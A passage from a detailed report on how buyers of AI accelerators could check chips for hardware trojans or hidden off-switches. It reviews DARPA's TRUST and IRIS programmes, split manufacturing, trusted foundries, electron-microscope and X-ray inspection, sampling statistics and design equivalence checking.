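The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, responded with a programme called TRUST in Integrated Circuits. It invited proposals on 7 March 2007 and received 29, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. On the same day, Collins (2007), in *DARPA "TRUST in IC's" Effort*, told a conference that DARPA assumed the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry and plenty of time. In October, the defence company Raytheon and the University of Southern California (USC) won the first contracts, worth $11.9 million and $13 million respectively.

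DARPA divided the work into three tasks, which Collins described in *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (2008):

- **Design.** The chip's design must contain everything in the specification and nothing else. Collins thought this might be the hardest task, because commercial design tools check that the required functions are present and generally do not look for extra ones.
- **Fabrication.** A chip from an untrusted foundry must match the layout that the designer sent.
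- **Programmable chips.** A field-programmable gate array must contain the configuration that the customer intended, and nobody must be able to change it later.

The first two tasks correspond to the first two claims a verifier of an AI chip must establish. The third covers part of the final claim, since a programmable chip can change after delivery, much as an accelerator's firmware can. Four years before Skorobogatov and Woods published their findings on the ProASIC3, Collins also warned that programmable chips might contain "private" functions known only to the manufacturer. *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* later noted that a customer has to check the manufacturer's silicon as well as the configuration, and that checking the silicon is as difficult as checking any custom chip.

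USC produced the test articles, a set of chips and design files on which every contractor could try its methods. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led the red team, and the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University worked out how to score the results. This was sounder than letting each group test its detector on its own trojans, as many academic studies do.

DARPA also decided that contractors should detect any change to a chip, whether or not it looked like a trojan. Contractors therefore did not have to guess what a saboteur wanted, but they had to allow for the harmless changes that foundries routinely make to a layout. For the fabrication task, DARPA relied heavily on reverse engineering. It planned to delayer a single chip and combine the results with X-rays and other nondestructive measurements of the remaining chips.

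### The targets and what they imply

DARPA set targets for the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. Collins illustrated the trade-off with a chip of a million transistors, two of them malicious. A test that flags five individual transistors, including one of the malicious ones, has a detection rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 4 in a million. A test that flags a whole adder of 2,048 transistors, including both malicious ones, has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but its false-alarm rate is 2,046 in a million, about 500 times higher.

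*Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits* (Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale, 2008) gives the targets for the first of the programme's three one-year phases. Contractors had to examine 100,000 transistors in 480 hours. They had to detect 90 per cent of the changed transistors in the fabrication and programmable-chip tasks and 80 per cent in the design task, while wrongly flagging no more than one transistor in a thousand. In later phases, they had to examine more transistors in less time, with fewer misses and false alarms.

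The detection target was less demanding than it sounds. If a trojan has ten transistors and the method misses each one independently with a probability of 10 per cent, it misses all ten only once in 10 billion attempts. In practice the misses may not be independent, which Collins listed among the open problems. The false-alarm target would have been the main difficulty on a large chip. A rate of one in a thousand produces 100 false alarms among 100,000 transistors, which an engineer could investigate by hand, but 80 million on an H100. Keeping the number to 100 on that chip would require a rate of one in 800 million. An inspector could start where several neighbouring transistors were flagged, since a trojan's gates are likely to be close together, but measurement faults can form clusters too.

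The targets also show why DARPA could not rely on power fingerprints alone. Suppose a method makes *N* independent decisions about clean material and never raises a false alarm. To be 90 per cent confident that its true false-alarm rate is below 0.001, the tester needs

(1 − 0.001)*ᴺ* ≤ 0.1

which gives an *N* of about 2,302. A method that judges individual transistors can make that many decisions on a small part of one chip. A method that only passes or fails the whole chip would need about 2,302 clean chips. Wilt and colleagues concluded that any such method would require many test articles. A buyer of 100,000 accelerators has enough chips, but no easy way to know which of them are clean.

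Wilt and colleagues also pointed out that the programme assumed the design was trustworthy at some stage, so the tester always had something to compare the chip with. A foreign buyer of NVIDIA's chips has no such reference, unlike a Pentagon contractor that sends its own layout to a foreign foundry. They added that a supplier's good record cannot establish trust, because an adversary may leave one design alone and change the next. On this reasoning, even a thorough inspection of an H20 would reveal little about the accelerator that replaced it.

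### What DARPA published and what stayed secret

The aims, organisation and first-phase targets of TRUST are public, but most of the results are not. *TRUST*, DARPA's page on the programme, gives no detection rates. The agency does not appear to have published how many of the changes in the test articles its contractors found, how many false alarms they raised, or how large a chip they could examine by the end of the programme.

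DARPA had set go/no-go milestones for each phase, and Raytheon received a further $10.7 million for the second phase in December 2008 and the same amount for the third in February 2010. These renewals are some indirect evidence that the company had made enough progress to continue, but DARPA could also have had other reasons.

The secrecy was at least partly deliberate. In 2005 the Defense Science Board had recommended that the government closely guard its ability to detect tampering, because an adversary who knew the methods could design around them. Cohen (2007), in testimony for the Institute for Defense Analyses, said that its studies had identified plausible threats to chips but that he could not describe them in public. The US government may therefore be better at finding trojans than the academic literature suggests. That would not reassure a foreign buyer, because the same knowledge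 would also help the government hide trojans.

### IRIS and SHIELD

In September 2010, while the third phase of TRUST was still under way, DARPA invited proposals for a successor called Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS). IRIS was meant to work out what a chip does from the chip itself and to determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified it. TRUST had probably not achieved this goal, since DARPA set it again for IRIS.

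IRIS is more relevant to a foreign buyer than TRUST, because someone who can derive a chip's functions from the hardware depends less on the designer's files. IRIS also included estimating how long a chip would last, which TRUST had not emphasised. Such estimates would help against sabotage that makes chips wear out early. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011) reported that USC again supplied the test articles, under contracts of $6.6 million and $8.4 million that ran until 2014. There seem to be no public figures on how well the methods worked in either programme.

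DARPA's SHIELD programme dealt with a different danger, counterfeit chips. Counterfeiters take used chips from discarded equipment, relabel them and sell them as new. *Compromised By Design* (Villasenor, 2013) described this practice as a growing concern for the defence industry. SHIELD developed a "dielet", a 0.1-millimetre chip that a manufacturer can attach to a product. According to AFCEA, an American association for military electronics, the dielet has about 100,000 transistors, a unique identity, an encryption circuit and a radio, and costs less than a cent. A handheld reader sends the dielet a query and checks the response against a database.

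A similar chip could help confirm that the accelerator in a rack is the one that left the factory, which is part of the third claim. It would not show what the accelerator contains. The buyer would also have to accept another small chip with a secret key and a radio, which someone could also suspect of having an undeclared function.

### Split manufacturing

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), DARPA's counterpart for the intelligence agencies, tried to prevent trojans instead of detecting them. Its Trusted Integrated Chips programme began in 2011 and used split manufacturing, as the lecture slides *IC Counterfeiting, Hardware Trojan Horses* record. (IARPA also funded work on faster imaging of chips, under the name Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics.)

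In split manufacturing, an advanced but untrusted foundry makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A trusted factory then adds the upper layers. The first foundry sees millions of gates but not all of the connections between them, so a saboteur there cannot easily tell which gates belong to, say, the root of trust. The trusted factory can use less advanced equipment because the upper wires are wider.

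The main weakness is that a saboteur can guess many of the missing connections. Design software places connected gates close together to keep the wires short, so two loose ends near each other were probably meant to connect. Splitting the chip at a lower layer hides more connections, but the trusted factory then has to make finer wires and align them precisely with another company's wafers. The method also doesn't prevent sabotage that requires no knowledge of the circuit.

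For an AI accelerator, the commercial obstacles to split manufacturing may be greater than the technical ones. NVIDIA and TSMC would have to let a second factory finish very expensive wafers, and any damage there would reduce the yield. Split manufacturing protects the designer from the foundry, so it would not help a foreign government that suspected NVIDIA itself unless that government ran the second factory and had the complete design. A government with the complete design could simply check it.

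### Trusted foundries and the move to measured assurance

While DARPA worked on detection, the Pentagon relied mainly on choosing who made its chips. The National Security Agency had its own factory, but by 2005 it was obsolete and too expensive to update. Under the Trusted Foundry programme, the government instead paid a commercial foundry in advance for a set amount of production each year, and lost any it did not use. The foundry employed staff with security clearances where necessary and kept records to show that it had made the parts as expected. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Foundry*, a budget document, gives the cost as $53.0 million in 2010 and $35.5 million in 2011.

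This arrangement reduces the number of people who could add a trojan, but it does not produce evidence about any particular chip. It also covers only some chips. Participants at a 2016 National Academies meeting explained that Pentagon policy required accredited suppliers for custom chips but not for commercial off-the-shelf parts. An NVIDIA accelerator is an off-the-shelf part, so under that policy even the American military could have bought one from an unaccredited supplier.

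The Defense Science Board suggested in 2005 that off-the-shelf parts were less risky if the manufacturer did not know where they were going, since a saboteur could not then single out one customer. Foreign buyers of AI chips are unlikely to have this protection, because export controls require the seller to know the customer. Chinese buyers of the H20 were even less likely to have it, because NVIDIA designed that chip for their market.

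The trusted-foundry model also became harder to sustain as chips advanced. The Defense Science Board estimated in 2005 that the Pentagon accounted for only 1 to 2 per cent of world demand for chips, too little to keep a leading factory in business. In its 2017 report, *Cyber Supply Chain*, another of the board's task forces rejected a government-owned foundry because of the capital cost. According to Circuits Assembly, the task force recommended that the Pentagon find a way to use advanced commercial foundries without relying exclusively on trust.

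The Pentagon had begun funding this before the report appeared. Its 2018 budget request shows spending on methods and standards for verifying chips rising from $3.0 million in 2016 to $19.2 million in 2017, and a line called "New Trust Approach" rising from $4.0 million to $47.8 million. The approach, known as measured assurance, bases confidence in a chip on tests and records of its manufacture as well as on its maker's reputation. It depends on good tests, which researchers are still trying to develop. The Office of Naval Research funded the 2026 study of always-on trojans, more than twenty years after the Defense Science Board's warning.

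## Inspecting chips under the microscope, from one sample to a whole shipment

Electrical tests can miss a small dormant trojan, but a microscope can show its gates even if nothing has triggered it. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) argues for imaging because it doesn't have to allow for the many ways a trojan might activate and act, as an electrical test does. But imaging is slow, and the best-established method destroys the chip, so the buyer can inspect only a sample and has to judge how far the result applies to the chips still in use.

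### Delayering and electron microscopy

A laboratory first takes the chip out of its package, then polishes and etches it to expose the layer it wants to photograph. The exposed surface has to be extremely flat, because an 800-square-millimetre accelerator is about 28 millimetres across, while the lowest metal layers are only a few tens of nanometres thick (Holler, Odstrcil and colleagues, 2020, *Chip Scan*). Exposing a single 30-nanometre layer across the whole chip is like levelling a kilometre of ground to within about a millimetre. Polishing too deep in any spot removes that part of the layer before it has been photographed.

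The laboratory then images the layer with a scanning electron microscope, which moves a narrow beam of electrons across the surface and measures the electrons that come back from each point. Each image covers a tiny area, so a single chip can require tens of thousands of images, according to the journal Engineering.

Software has to work out where each picture belongs on the layout. *EVHA* (2022) describes a computer-vision system for this work that combines the position recorded by the microscope's moving stage with features in the picture. Chips are very repetitive, which makes alignment harder. One patch of memory looks much like the next, so a picture might fit the layout equally well in several places.

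Next, the software divides each picture into wires, contacts and vias, the vertical connections between layers. Neural networks do this better than older image processing, according to *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (Lee, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), but they need many example images, and few organisations can afford to delayer enough chips to produce them. The software then checks that the pictures show everything in the layout and nothing extra. Real wires have rounded corners and uneven widths, so they don't match the layout exactly. Holler and colleagues therefore compare the connections, allowing a wire to be wider than designed as long as it does not touch a different neighbour.

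An engineer has to resolve the mismatches that remain. Many will come from dirt, polishing damage or the small adjustments that foundries normally make to a layout. The engineer can take another picture at higher magnification or check the same place on a second chip, since a change in the masks appears on every chip and dust rarely lands in the same place twice. If the mismatch is real, someone has to work out what the extra gates do.

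All of this assumes that the inspector has the chip's layout and that the layout itself contains no undeclared logic. An inspector without the layout would have to reconstruct the circuit from the microscope images. Companies already do this in patent disputes, but it takes much more work than comparing the images with a layout.

### A test on chips from 90 to 28 nm

In 2022 Puschner and colleagues tried the procedure on four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. The chips had already been made, so one team simulated trojans by editing the layouts, so that each chip differed from its supposed design in a few places. A second team looked for the differences without knowing what or where they were. It found 37 of the 40 (92.5 per cent), according to Tupe (2023), in *German Researchers Devise New Method to Detect Manipulations in Chips*. It also raised 500 false alarms and had the most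 trouble with the 28 nm chip.

Editing the layout is a fair way to test the comparison because the software only has to detect a difference, whichever side changed. The study used real chips and a blind search, which makes it stronger evidence than most studies of trojan detection. But it tested only 40 changes, so the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 98 per cent. The 28 nm process is also several generations older than the ones used for AI accelerators, and the method had already begun to perform worse at 28 nm.

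The false alarms may be a bigger obstacle than the misses. The images covered several hundred thousand cells. If the total was about half a million, the software wrongly flagged about one cell in 1,000. An H100 has about 100 million transistors per square millimetre, or 25 million gates at four transistors each. At the same rate, one square millimetre would produce 25,000 false alarms. Checking each for a minute would take an engineer more than 400 hours.

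Some of these alarms could be avoided. Tupe reports that a speck of dust or a hair can hide a whole row of cells, and that the researchers suggested working in a clean room. They also thought a better algorithm could improve the results at 28 nm.

Puschner and colleagues imaged only the lowest layers of each chip. This is a sensible way to save effort, because a trojan that adds gates must add transistors, which appear in those layers. However, it would miss a trojan that only reroutes wires in higher layers.

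### X-ray ptychography

X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle an inspector can see every layer without removing any. But lenses cannot produce X-ray images at the finest scales, so researchers use ptychography instead. They scan a narrow X-ray beam across the chip in small, overlapping spots. A detector records the pattern of scattered X-rays at each spot, and a computer works out what structure would produce all the patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image.

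In early work at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, researchers had to carve a small pillar out of the chip, because a flat chip absorbed too many of the X-rays that entered it edge-on. In a 2019 study, Holler and colleagues set the beam at an angle to the chip's surface, which let them leave the chip flat. They polished the silicon of a chip made on a 16 nm process down to 20 micrometres. They first scanned an area 300 micrometres square at a resolution of 500 nanometres, which took 30 hours, and then a region 40 micrometres across at 19 nanometres, which took 60 hours.

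They also used software to compare part of the lowest metal layer with the layout, and the connections matched. When they replaced a small piece of the layout with a fake pattern, the software found it, and it could also detect missing metal. This shows that the comparison can work on X-ray images, but a few planted errors in one layer are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

At the speed of the second scan, one square millimetre would take about five and a half years and a whole accelerator more than 4,000 years. The microscope also only accepts chips of up to 1.2 by 1.2 centimetres, so the accelerator would not fit. Holler and colleagues expected better X-ray sources and optics to make the beam 10,000 times more intense, which would allow a scan of one square millimetre at 50 nanometres in under 30 hours. Even then, an accelerator would take nearly three years. A resolution of 50 nanometres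 would also be too coarse for the newest chips, since the metal wires on a 2 nm process have a spacing of about 20 nanometres, according to Flashbots.

In 2024 the Swiss group improved its resolution from about 15 nanometres to 4 by replacing each long exposure with a burst of short ones. The short exposures showed that the X-ray beam was wobbling slightly, and the computer could then correct for it, as Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) explains. Flaherty's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record* identifies the chip as an AMD processor. The original paper, *High-performance 4-nm-resolution X-ray tomography using burst ptychography* (2024), reports that the images showed individual transistors.

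The scan took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory cut to one. Physics Today does not give the volume scanned, so we cannot work out how long a whole chip would take. The same group wrote in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) that such X-ray methods were still too slow for large-scale inspection. Finer resolution also makes thick samples harder to image, because the depth over which a picture stays sharp shrinks with the square of the resolution. Going from 19 to 4 nanometres cuts that depth by a factor of about 22. Aidukas and colleagues recovered at least a factor of ten with a new reconstruction method, and they are looking for ways to scan faster and with a lower dose, since X-rays can damage the chip.

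The source upgrade is now complete, and Holler (2026) has described new optics for the experiment and a fast shutter to cope with the higher X-ray power. Other groups have also made progress:

- Batey, Rau and Cipiccia (2022), in *High-speed X-ray ptychographic tomography*, scanned a cube 20 micrometres on a side in under three hours. They recorded flat images at up to 273 square micrometres a second. At that rate, one view of an accelerator would take about 34 days, and a three-dimensional picture needs many views.
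- *BeST* (2026) reports a scan of a 40 nm commercial microcontroller at a German synchrotron, the building-sized kind of machine that produces these X-rays. Each point in the resulting picture was 8.8 nanometres across.
- *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector for fast, lab-based nanoscale x-ray* (2026) describes a tool that needs no synchrotron. It imaged about 1,200 cubic micrometres of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with 240 hours using an earlier detector, and two hours might have been enough.

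The laboratory tool may be the most useful of these for a foreign buyer, because a government may not have access to any of the more than a dozen suitable synchrotrons. However, a 130 nm chip has much coarser features than an AI accelerator. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a small region that another method has flagged.

Engineering and others call X-ray ptychography nondestructive, and it does leave the chip's layers intact. But inspectors have to take the chip out of its package and remove most of its silicon, so an accelerator inspected this way would be unlikely to return to a server.

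### Infrared inspection of intact chips

Andrew "bunnie" Huang, a hardware designer, has proposed a much cheaper method, called Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS), that leaves the chip working. Silicon is transparent to short-wave infrared light but metal is not, so a camera pointed at the back of a chip can photograph the lowest metal layer through the silicon. According to Flashbots, the pattern in that layer shows which areas contain no transistors. It does not show how the transistors connect, and the higher wiring stays hidden.

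Infrared inspection can therefore reveal a large block of logic where the design has none. A trigger would be harder to see. Flashbots considers one that compares 64 bits with a fixed value, which needs more than 100 gates and 400 transistors. At the H100's average density, 400 transistors would occupy about 4 square micrometres, a square 2 micrometres on a side. The light's wavelength is a little over one micrometre, so the trigger would appear as a blur a few dots across. An inspector might notice it in a gap but probably not in a crowded area, and the much smaller A2 trojan would be even harder to notice.

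*Rapid mapping* (short title) proposed using light to identify whole gates instead of resolving individual transistors. This is reasonable for chips with gates about a micrometre wide, but an average gate on an H100 occupies a square only about 0.2 micrometres on a side, too small for infrared light to separate from its neighbours. The paper also estimated that an ordinary laser-scanning microscope would need between several hours and tens of days to record a chip.

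Huang's infrared inspection method is meant to be used with other checks. Designers could use scan chains and redundant circuits to force any effective trojan to be large, and inspectors would then look for large additions in infrared images. Nobody has yet proved how large a trojan would have to be. Flashbots also lists the method's performance on newer processes as an open question, and considers doping changes especially hard for it to detect.

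Inspection can also make governance logic less secure, because the inspector has to see the bare back of the chip. This rules out some of the coatings and meshes that designers use to protect secrets from the owner. A government that wants to stop owners from extracting a location key will want protection that a suspicious buyer will want removed. Manufacturers could add the protection after inspection, but later inspectors could then check only the protection, not the chip beneath it.

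| Method | What it can show | What it misses | What happens to the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayering and electron microscopy | Gates and wires, one layer at a time | Areas hidden by dirt or lost in polishing; doping changes, without extra images | Destroyed |
| X-ray ptychography | Wires and transistors in three dimensions | Anything outside a very small region | Thinned and out of its package, but with its layers in place |
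| Infrared inspection | Large areas with and without transistors | Higher wiring and small additions | Still works, if its back is accessible |

### How long it takes to image an accelerator

Only delayering currently offers enough detail over a large enough area to check an accelerator's layout. For an 800-square-millimetre chip and pixels 5 nanometres wide, each layer needs

800 mm² ÷ (5 nm)² = 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels.

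Suppose the microscope has one beam and records 20 million pixels a second, an assumed speed for a fast instrument, not a measured one. One layer would then take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, and at one byte per pixel its images would fill 32 terabytes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives 100 layers as the upper figure for modern chips. Imaging that many layers one after another would take just over five years, not counting the time for polishing, focusing and moving the chip. The pixels may also be too large, since wires with a spacing of 20 nanometres would be only about two pixels wide. Halving the pixel width would quadruple the imaging time.

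Baker and colleagues suggest three ways to do the imaging in parallel. A laboratory could delayer many copies of the chip, each to a different depth, and image all the layers at once. It could image the same layer on several copies, which it needs to do anyway to remove noise. It could also use several electron beams on one layer, or slice the chip and scan the pieces separately. With 100 chips and 100 microscopes, the five years of imaging would fall to 18.5 days. If each microscope also had 100 beams, the imaging would take less than five hours.

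Baker and colleagues warn that spreading the layers over 100 copies would need more and better equipment and would destroy more chips. They mention a machine with 260,000 electron beams, but it writes photolithography masks and does not inspect chips. The combined picture would also mix layers from different copies, so it would not show any one chip completely. It would show a trojan that is in the masks, because every copy has it, but a trojan in a single copy would appear only if that copy happened to supply the right layer.

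A laboratory can also save time by imaging only part of the chip. A security block of one square millimetre, such as a root of trust, has 4 × 10¹⁰ pixels per layer, which one beam could record in about 33 minutes. All 100 layers would take 56 hours, so a well-equipped government could probably check a root of trust within weeks, including the polishing. The first code that the root of trust runs is often permanent. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors may also need to image the memory that holds this code, because malicious start-up code could hide itself from attestation.

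Inspectors would also have to look outside the security block. Baker and colleagues point out that a root of trust could be a decoy with no real connection to the rest of the chip, so inspectors have to follow its wires to the circuits it is supposed to control. More importantly, a hidden off-switch could be outside the security block, next to any circuit the accelerator needs to run. A root of trust that passes inspection is therefore good evidence about how the chip protects its keys and checks its firmware, but weak evidence that the chip has no hidden off-switch.

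A better compromise would be to image every layer of the security block, but only the lowest few layers of the rest of the chip. Imaging the lowest three layers would take one beam about eight weeks and should reveal gates added anywhere on the chip, but not changes confined to the higher wiring.

### From one chip to a shipment

Whether a buyer can generalize from one inspected chip to the rest depends on how the saboteur made the change. If the trojan is in masks that the foundry used for every chip, it appears in every sample, and one thorough inspection is enough. Trojans added by the designer, and most added by the foundry, are of this kind. The buyer might destroy two or three chips to tell real differences from dust, but destroying hundreds would add little.

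The calculation is different if only some chips contain the trojan, for example because the foundry used a second set of masks for part of the order or a dealer mixed in altered chips. Suppose a share *f* of the chips is bad and the buyer inspects *n* of them at random. If the inspection never misses a trojan, the probability of finding at least one bad chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)*ⁿ*.

The table shows how many chips the buyer must destroy for a 95 per cent chance of detection. The costs are based on an assumed price of $30,000 per accelerator and exclude laboratory work.

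| Share of bad chips | Chips to destroy | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 | $0.9 million |
| 1 per cent | 299 | $9 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 | $90 million |

A shipment of 100,000 accelerators would cost $3 billion at this price, so $9 million is 0.3 per cent of the total. A state that had serious doubts could afford it. But if 1 per cent of the shipment is bad, that is 1,000 chips, and a saboteur may need far fewer. If 100 chips, or 0.1 per cent of the shipment, stopped at the same moment, they could interrupt several large training runs. The buyer would have to destroy about 3,000 chips to be reasonably sure of finding one of them. If a single chip is bad, perhaps because it will handle an especially sensitive model, the buyer would have to destroy 95,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

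Laboratory time could be a tighter limit than price. Imaging 299 accelerators in full on one beam would take about 1,500 years. Imaging only five layers of a one-square-millimetre block on each chip would take 35 days for the whole sample, again excluding polishing. It would therefore make sense for a buyer to inspect one or two chips thoroughly for changes in the masks and quickly check the rest where a difference would matter most.

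A change to a mask affects every chip on a wafer, so the buyer could inspect even fewer chips, one from each wafer, and still find the change. However, the buyer would have to know which chips came from which wafer, and those records belong to the foundry.

### When the inspection can miss a trojan

No inspection is perfect. If it finds the trojan in a bad chip with probability *d*, the chance that the sample reveals anything becomes

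1 − (1 − *fd*)*ⁿ*.

With *d* at 92.5 per cent, the detection rate from 2022, the buyer would need to inspect 323 chips instead of 299 to find a 1 per cent share. With *d* at 50 per cent, it would need to inspect 598. Imperfect inspection therefore seems a modest problem that the buyer can solve by paying to inspect more chips.

The formula assumes that each miss is independent, which is true of misses caused by dust but may not hold for other causes. The software may have been unable to detect the three changes that Puschner and colleagues missed, in which case it would have missed them on the next thousand chips as well. A saboteur who knows the method will look for a change of this kind. Inspecting more samples reduces the risk from random misses, but finding changes that the software can't detect requires a different method, such as X-rays or images at higher magnification.

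The number of false alarms also grows with the size of the sample. An inspector looking for a change in the masks can dismiss most of them by checking a second chip. But when only 1 per cent of chips may be bad, a clean second chip doesn't show that the first is clean, so engineers have to investigate each alarm on the chip where it occurred.

### Who draws the sample and what happens to the rest

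The formulas also assume a random sample. A seller who chose the sample, or knew in advance which serial numbers the buyer would inspect, could make sure those chips were clean. The buyer should therefore take delivery of the whole shipment and then draw the sample using random numbers that nobody could have predicted.

This is enough for a government that only wants to satisfy itself, but not when several parties have to trust the result, because the buyer and the manufacturer might collude. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, notes from a workshop of cryptographers, outlines a scheme for that case. The seller registers every chip in a public record. A public source of random numbers is then used to select chips for analysis, and later to assign each remaining chip to a buyer. Assigning buyers at random makes it difficult to aim a bad chip at one customer. A whistleblower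 could also put down a deposit and name a chip for inspection.

The organisers could also test the inspectors by secretly including altered chips, which a lazy or corrupt inspector would pass. But the manufacturer has to make these decoys, which gives it an excuse to produce altered chips. The workshop also found no clear rule for what should happen when an inspector misses a decoy or flags a chip that is not on the list of decoys.

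Sampling may also deter a saboteur who expects to be caught. If the saboteur is caught with probability *p* and loses *C* when caught, but gains *R* by succeeding, the attack makes sense only when (1 − *p*)*R* is greater than *pC*. If *p* is 95 per cent, the gain would have to be more than 19 times the loss. That would probably deter a company that depends on its reputation, but a government that expects a war might well accept the risk.

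After the inspection, someone could replace good chips with bad ones. The simplest defence is for the buyer to keep the shipment under guard from delivery to installation. The buyer also has to treat spare parts as a new shipment, since a replacement for an accelerator that fails two years later was not in the shipment from which the original sample was drawn.

A buyer who cannot guard the chips needs a way to recognise them. Each chip can identify itself by signing a random challenge with its private key, but if the factory loaded that key, it may have kept a copy and could put it in another chip. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) recommends using a physical unclonable function instead. This is a circuit whose output depends on tiny, uncontrollable differences in the chip's transistors and wires. Each time the chip starts, it corrects this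 output for noise from heat and voltage and turns it into a key, so nobody has to load or store one. In principle, not even the manufacturer can make a second chip with the same key.

Such circuits are already common in small connected devices, though Bellemare says that researchers need to understand their weaknesses better. If the buyer distrusts the designer, inspectors would have to check this circuit in the sample before relying on it to identify the other chips, because a circuit specified as an unclonable function might calculate its output from a number that the designer knows. A doping change that made the output more predictable would be hard to find.

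### Packages with several dies

An accelerator package contains more than one piece of silicon, or die. Blackwell has two large processor dies and stacks of memory. If the two processor dies come from the same masks, a thorough search for a change in those masks needs to cover only one die. When searching for a change made to only some of the dies, the buyer gets two samples from each destroyed package. By imaging both, it could find a 1 per cent share of bad processor dies with 150 packages instead of 299, provided the bad dies were spread at random.

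The memory adds work because its stacks come from other manufacturers and contain many dies. The buyer would have to inspect each type and have the right layout for it. Memory is a less convenient place than the processor for a hidden licence check, but it is a good place to steal model weights and customers' data, which pass through it. Somebody could also replace a single die, and a key in the processor would identify only the processor, not the memory beside it.

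### Proving a finding after the chip is destroyed

If an inspector finds a trojan in the masks shared by every chip and the manufacturer denies it, the inspector can publish the trojan's position, and any laboratory with another chip of the same model can look there. If Chinese inspectors had found an off-switch in the H20's masks, this way they could have proved to other governments that the circuit existed. They would still have had to persuade people that it was malicious.

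A trojan in only a few chips is much harder to prove. The inspector has photographs of layers that the inspection destroyed, and the manufacturer can say that they come from a different chip or that someone altered the files. The inspected chip can no longer sign anything to prove its identity. The inspector may also be lying, since a government that wants to favour its own chip industry has a motive to frame a foreign supplier.

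The workshop notes suggest stopping the inspection partway, so that the chip's remains can support the claim. This works if the suspicious gates are still there, and a careful laboratory would stop as soon as it found a serious mismatch in the transistor layers. Someone must then show which chip the remains came from. The notes say hardware watermarks might help but need more research. The laboratory could also have the chip sign a challenge in front of witnesses from both sides before the work begins, then keep the chip in their sight until the end. The notes compare such public analysis to a vote recount. Analyzing 299 chips this way would be slow, but the parties could reserve it for a second chip from the same batch after the first had raised an alarm.

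Flashbots proposes sending any suspicious result to a second inspector, and asks whether microscopes could sign their own images. A signed image would be harder to forge, but the parties would then have to trust the microscope's maker. X-ray ptychography is slow, but it leaves the chip's layers intact, so an expert chosen by the manufacturer can examine the same gates in the same chip. An inspector could use infrared light or electrical tests to choose suspicious chips, then X-ray a small part of each before anyone delayered it.

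Images detailed enough to prove that a circuit was added also reveal the manufacturer's legitimate circuits around it. Lee and colleagues investigated whether laboratories could train image-reading software together without sharing their images. Each participant trained the software on its own images and shared only the resulting adjustments to the software. The combined software performed better than software trained by a single participant, but an attacker could reconstruct the private images from the adjustments. A manufacturer that cooperates with inspectors therefore has to accept some risk to its trade secrets, and will probably want to limit any evidence to the few square micrometres in dispute.

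## Checking that the design contains only the declared governance logic

A microscope can show that a chip matches its layout, but if an engineer at NVIDIA had put a hidden off-switch into the hardware description, the layout and the chip would both contain it. A buyer who suspects the designer therefore has to examine the design itself. Baker and colleagues note that research on hardware security often treats the manufacturer as the untrusted party, and that distrusting the designer as well creates further problems. All the methods for addressing these problems need the designer's files, so this section assumes that the designer has handed over the code, the netlist and the layout.

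### Why "anything else" is the harder question

In January 2013 two American research bodies, the Computing Community Consortium and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, held a workshop on trustworthy chips. Its report, *Research Needs for Secure, Trustworthy, and Reliable Semiconductors*, observed, much as Collins had in 2008, that chip companies put most of their effort into answering "Does the chip do what it was designed to do?" and very little into answering "Does it do anything else?"

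An engineer can answer the first question by working through a list of the specification's requirements. If the chip must answer location challenges, the engineer sends it some and checks the replies. The second question has no such list because it covers everything the specification leaves out. A specification can run to thousands of pages and still omit what the chip must never do. According to CCC and SRC, early models of a chip are often deliberately vague about security to leave engineers more freedom later.

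Blocks bought from other firms are no easier to check. *Design for Assurance* (2023), which covers such blocks, points out that there is no strict line between a trojan and a design flaw that tests rarely reach.

### Comparing the code, the netlist and the layout

Equivalence checking compares two versions of a design. It either proves that they behave identically or finds a case in which they differ. To compare the code with the netlist, the software works roughly as follows:

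1. It pairs each register and output in the code with its counterpart in the netlist.
2. For each pair, it builds a formula that is true whenever the two would take different values on the next tick of the clock.
3. A solver searches for any combination of inputs and register values that makes the formula true.
4. If no such combination exists for any pair, the two versions are equivalent.

Unlike a test, this covers every possible input, including a 128-bit value that no tester would guess. Other software then works out the transistors and wires from the shapes in the layout and compares the result with the netlist. Chip companies already do all this to find mistakes, but a verifier who distrusts the designer would have to repeat it with independent software.

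The check would expose an edit to the netlist that left the code untouched, but not an off-switch in the original code, because both versions would contain it. It is still very useful, because a verifier who has proved that the layout implements the code only has to search the code. The formulas describe only digital logic, so Baker and colleagues add that the verifier must also rule out analog additions, such as A2's capacitor.

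A more direct check would be to rerun the design software on the same code and see whether it produces the same layout. Programmers do something similar to confirm that a finished program matches its published source. Baker and colleagues give two reasons why this is hard for chips. First, the tools may be nondeterministic for the sake of efficiency, so two runs on the same code can place the gates differently. An honest designer's layout might then differ from the rebuilt one in millions of places. Second, the computation is enormous. They cite an Amazon Web Services figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single design.

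The cores are probably the smaller obstacle. At an assumed 4 cents per core-hour, 100,000 cores would cost about $3 million for a month, or a thousandth of the price of a $3 billion shipment. A single rebuild may need less than Amazon's figure, which describes design work in general and comes from a company that sells computing. Nondeterminism is more serious because money does not remove it. The designer could perhaps run the tools repeatably, but would have to plan for this from the start and hand over the exact versions and settings.

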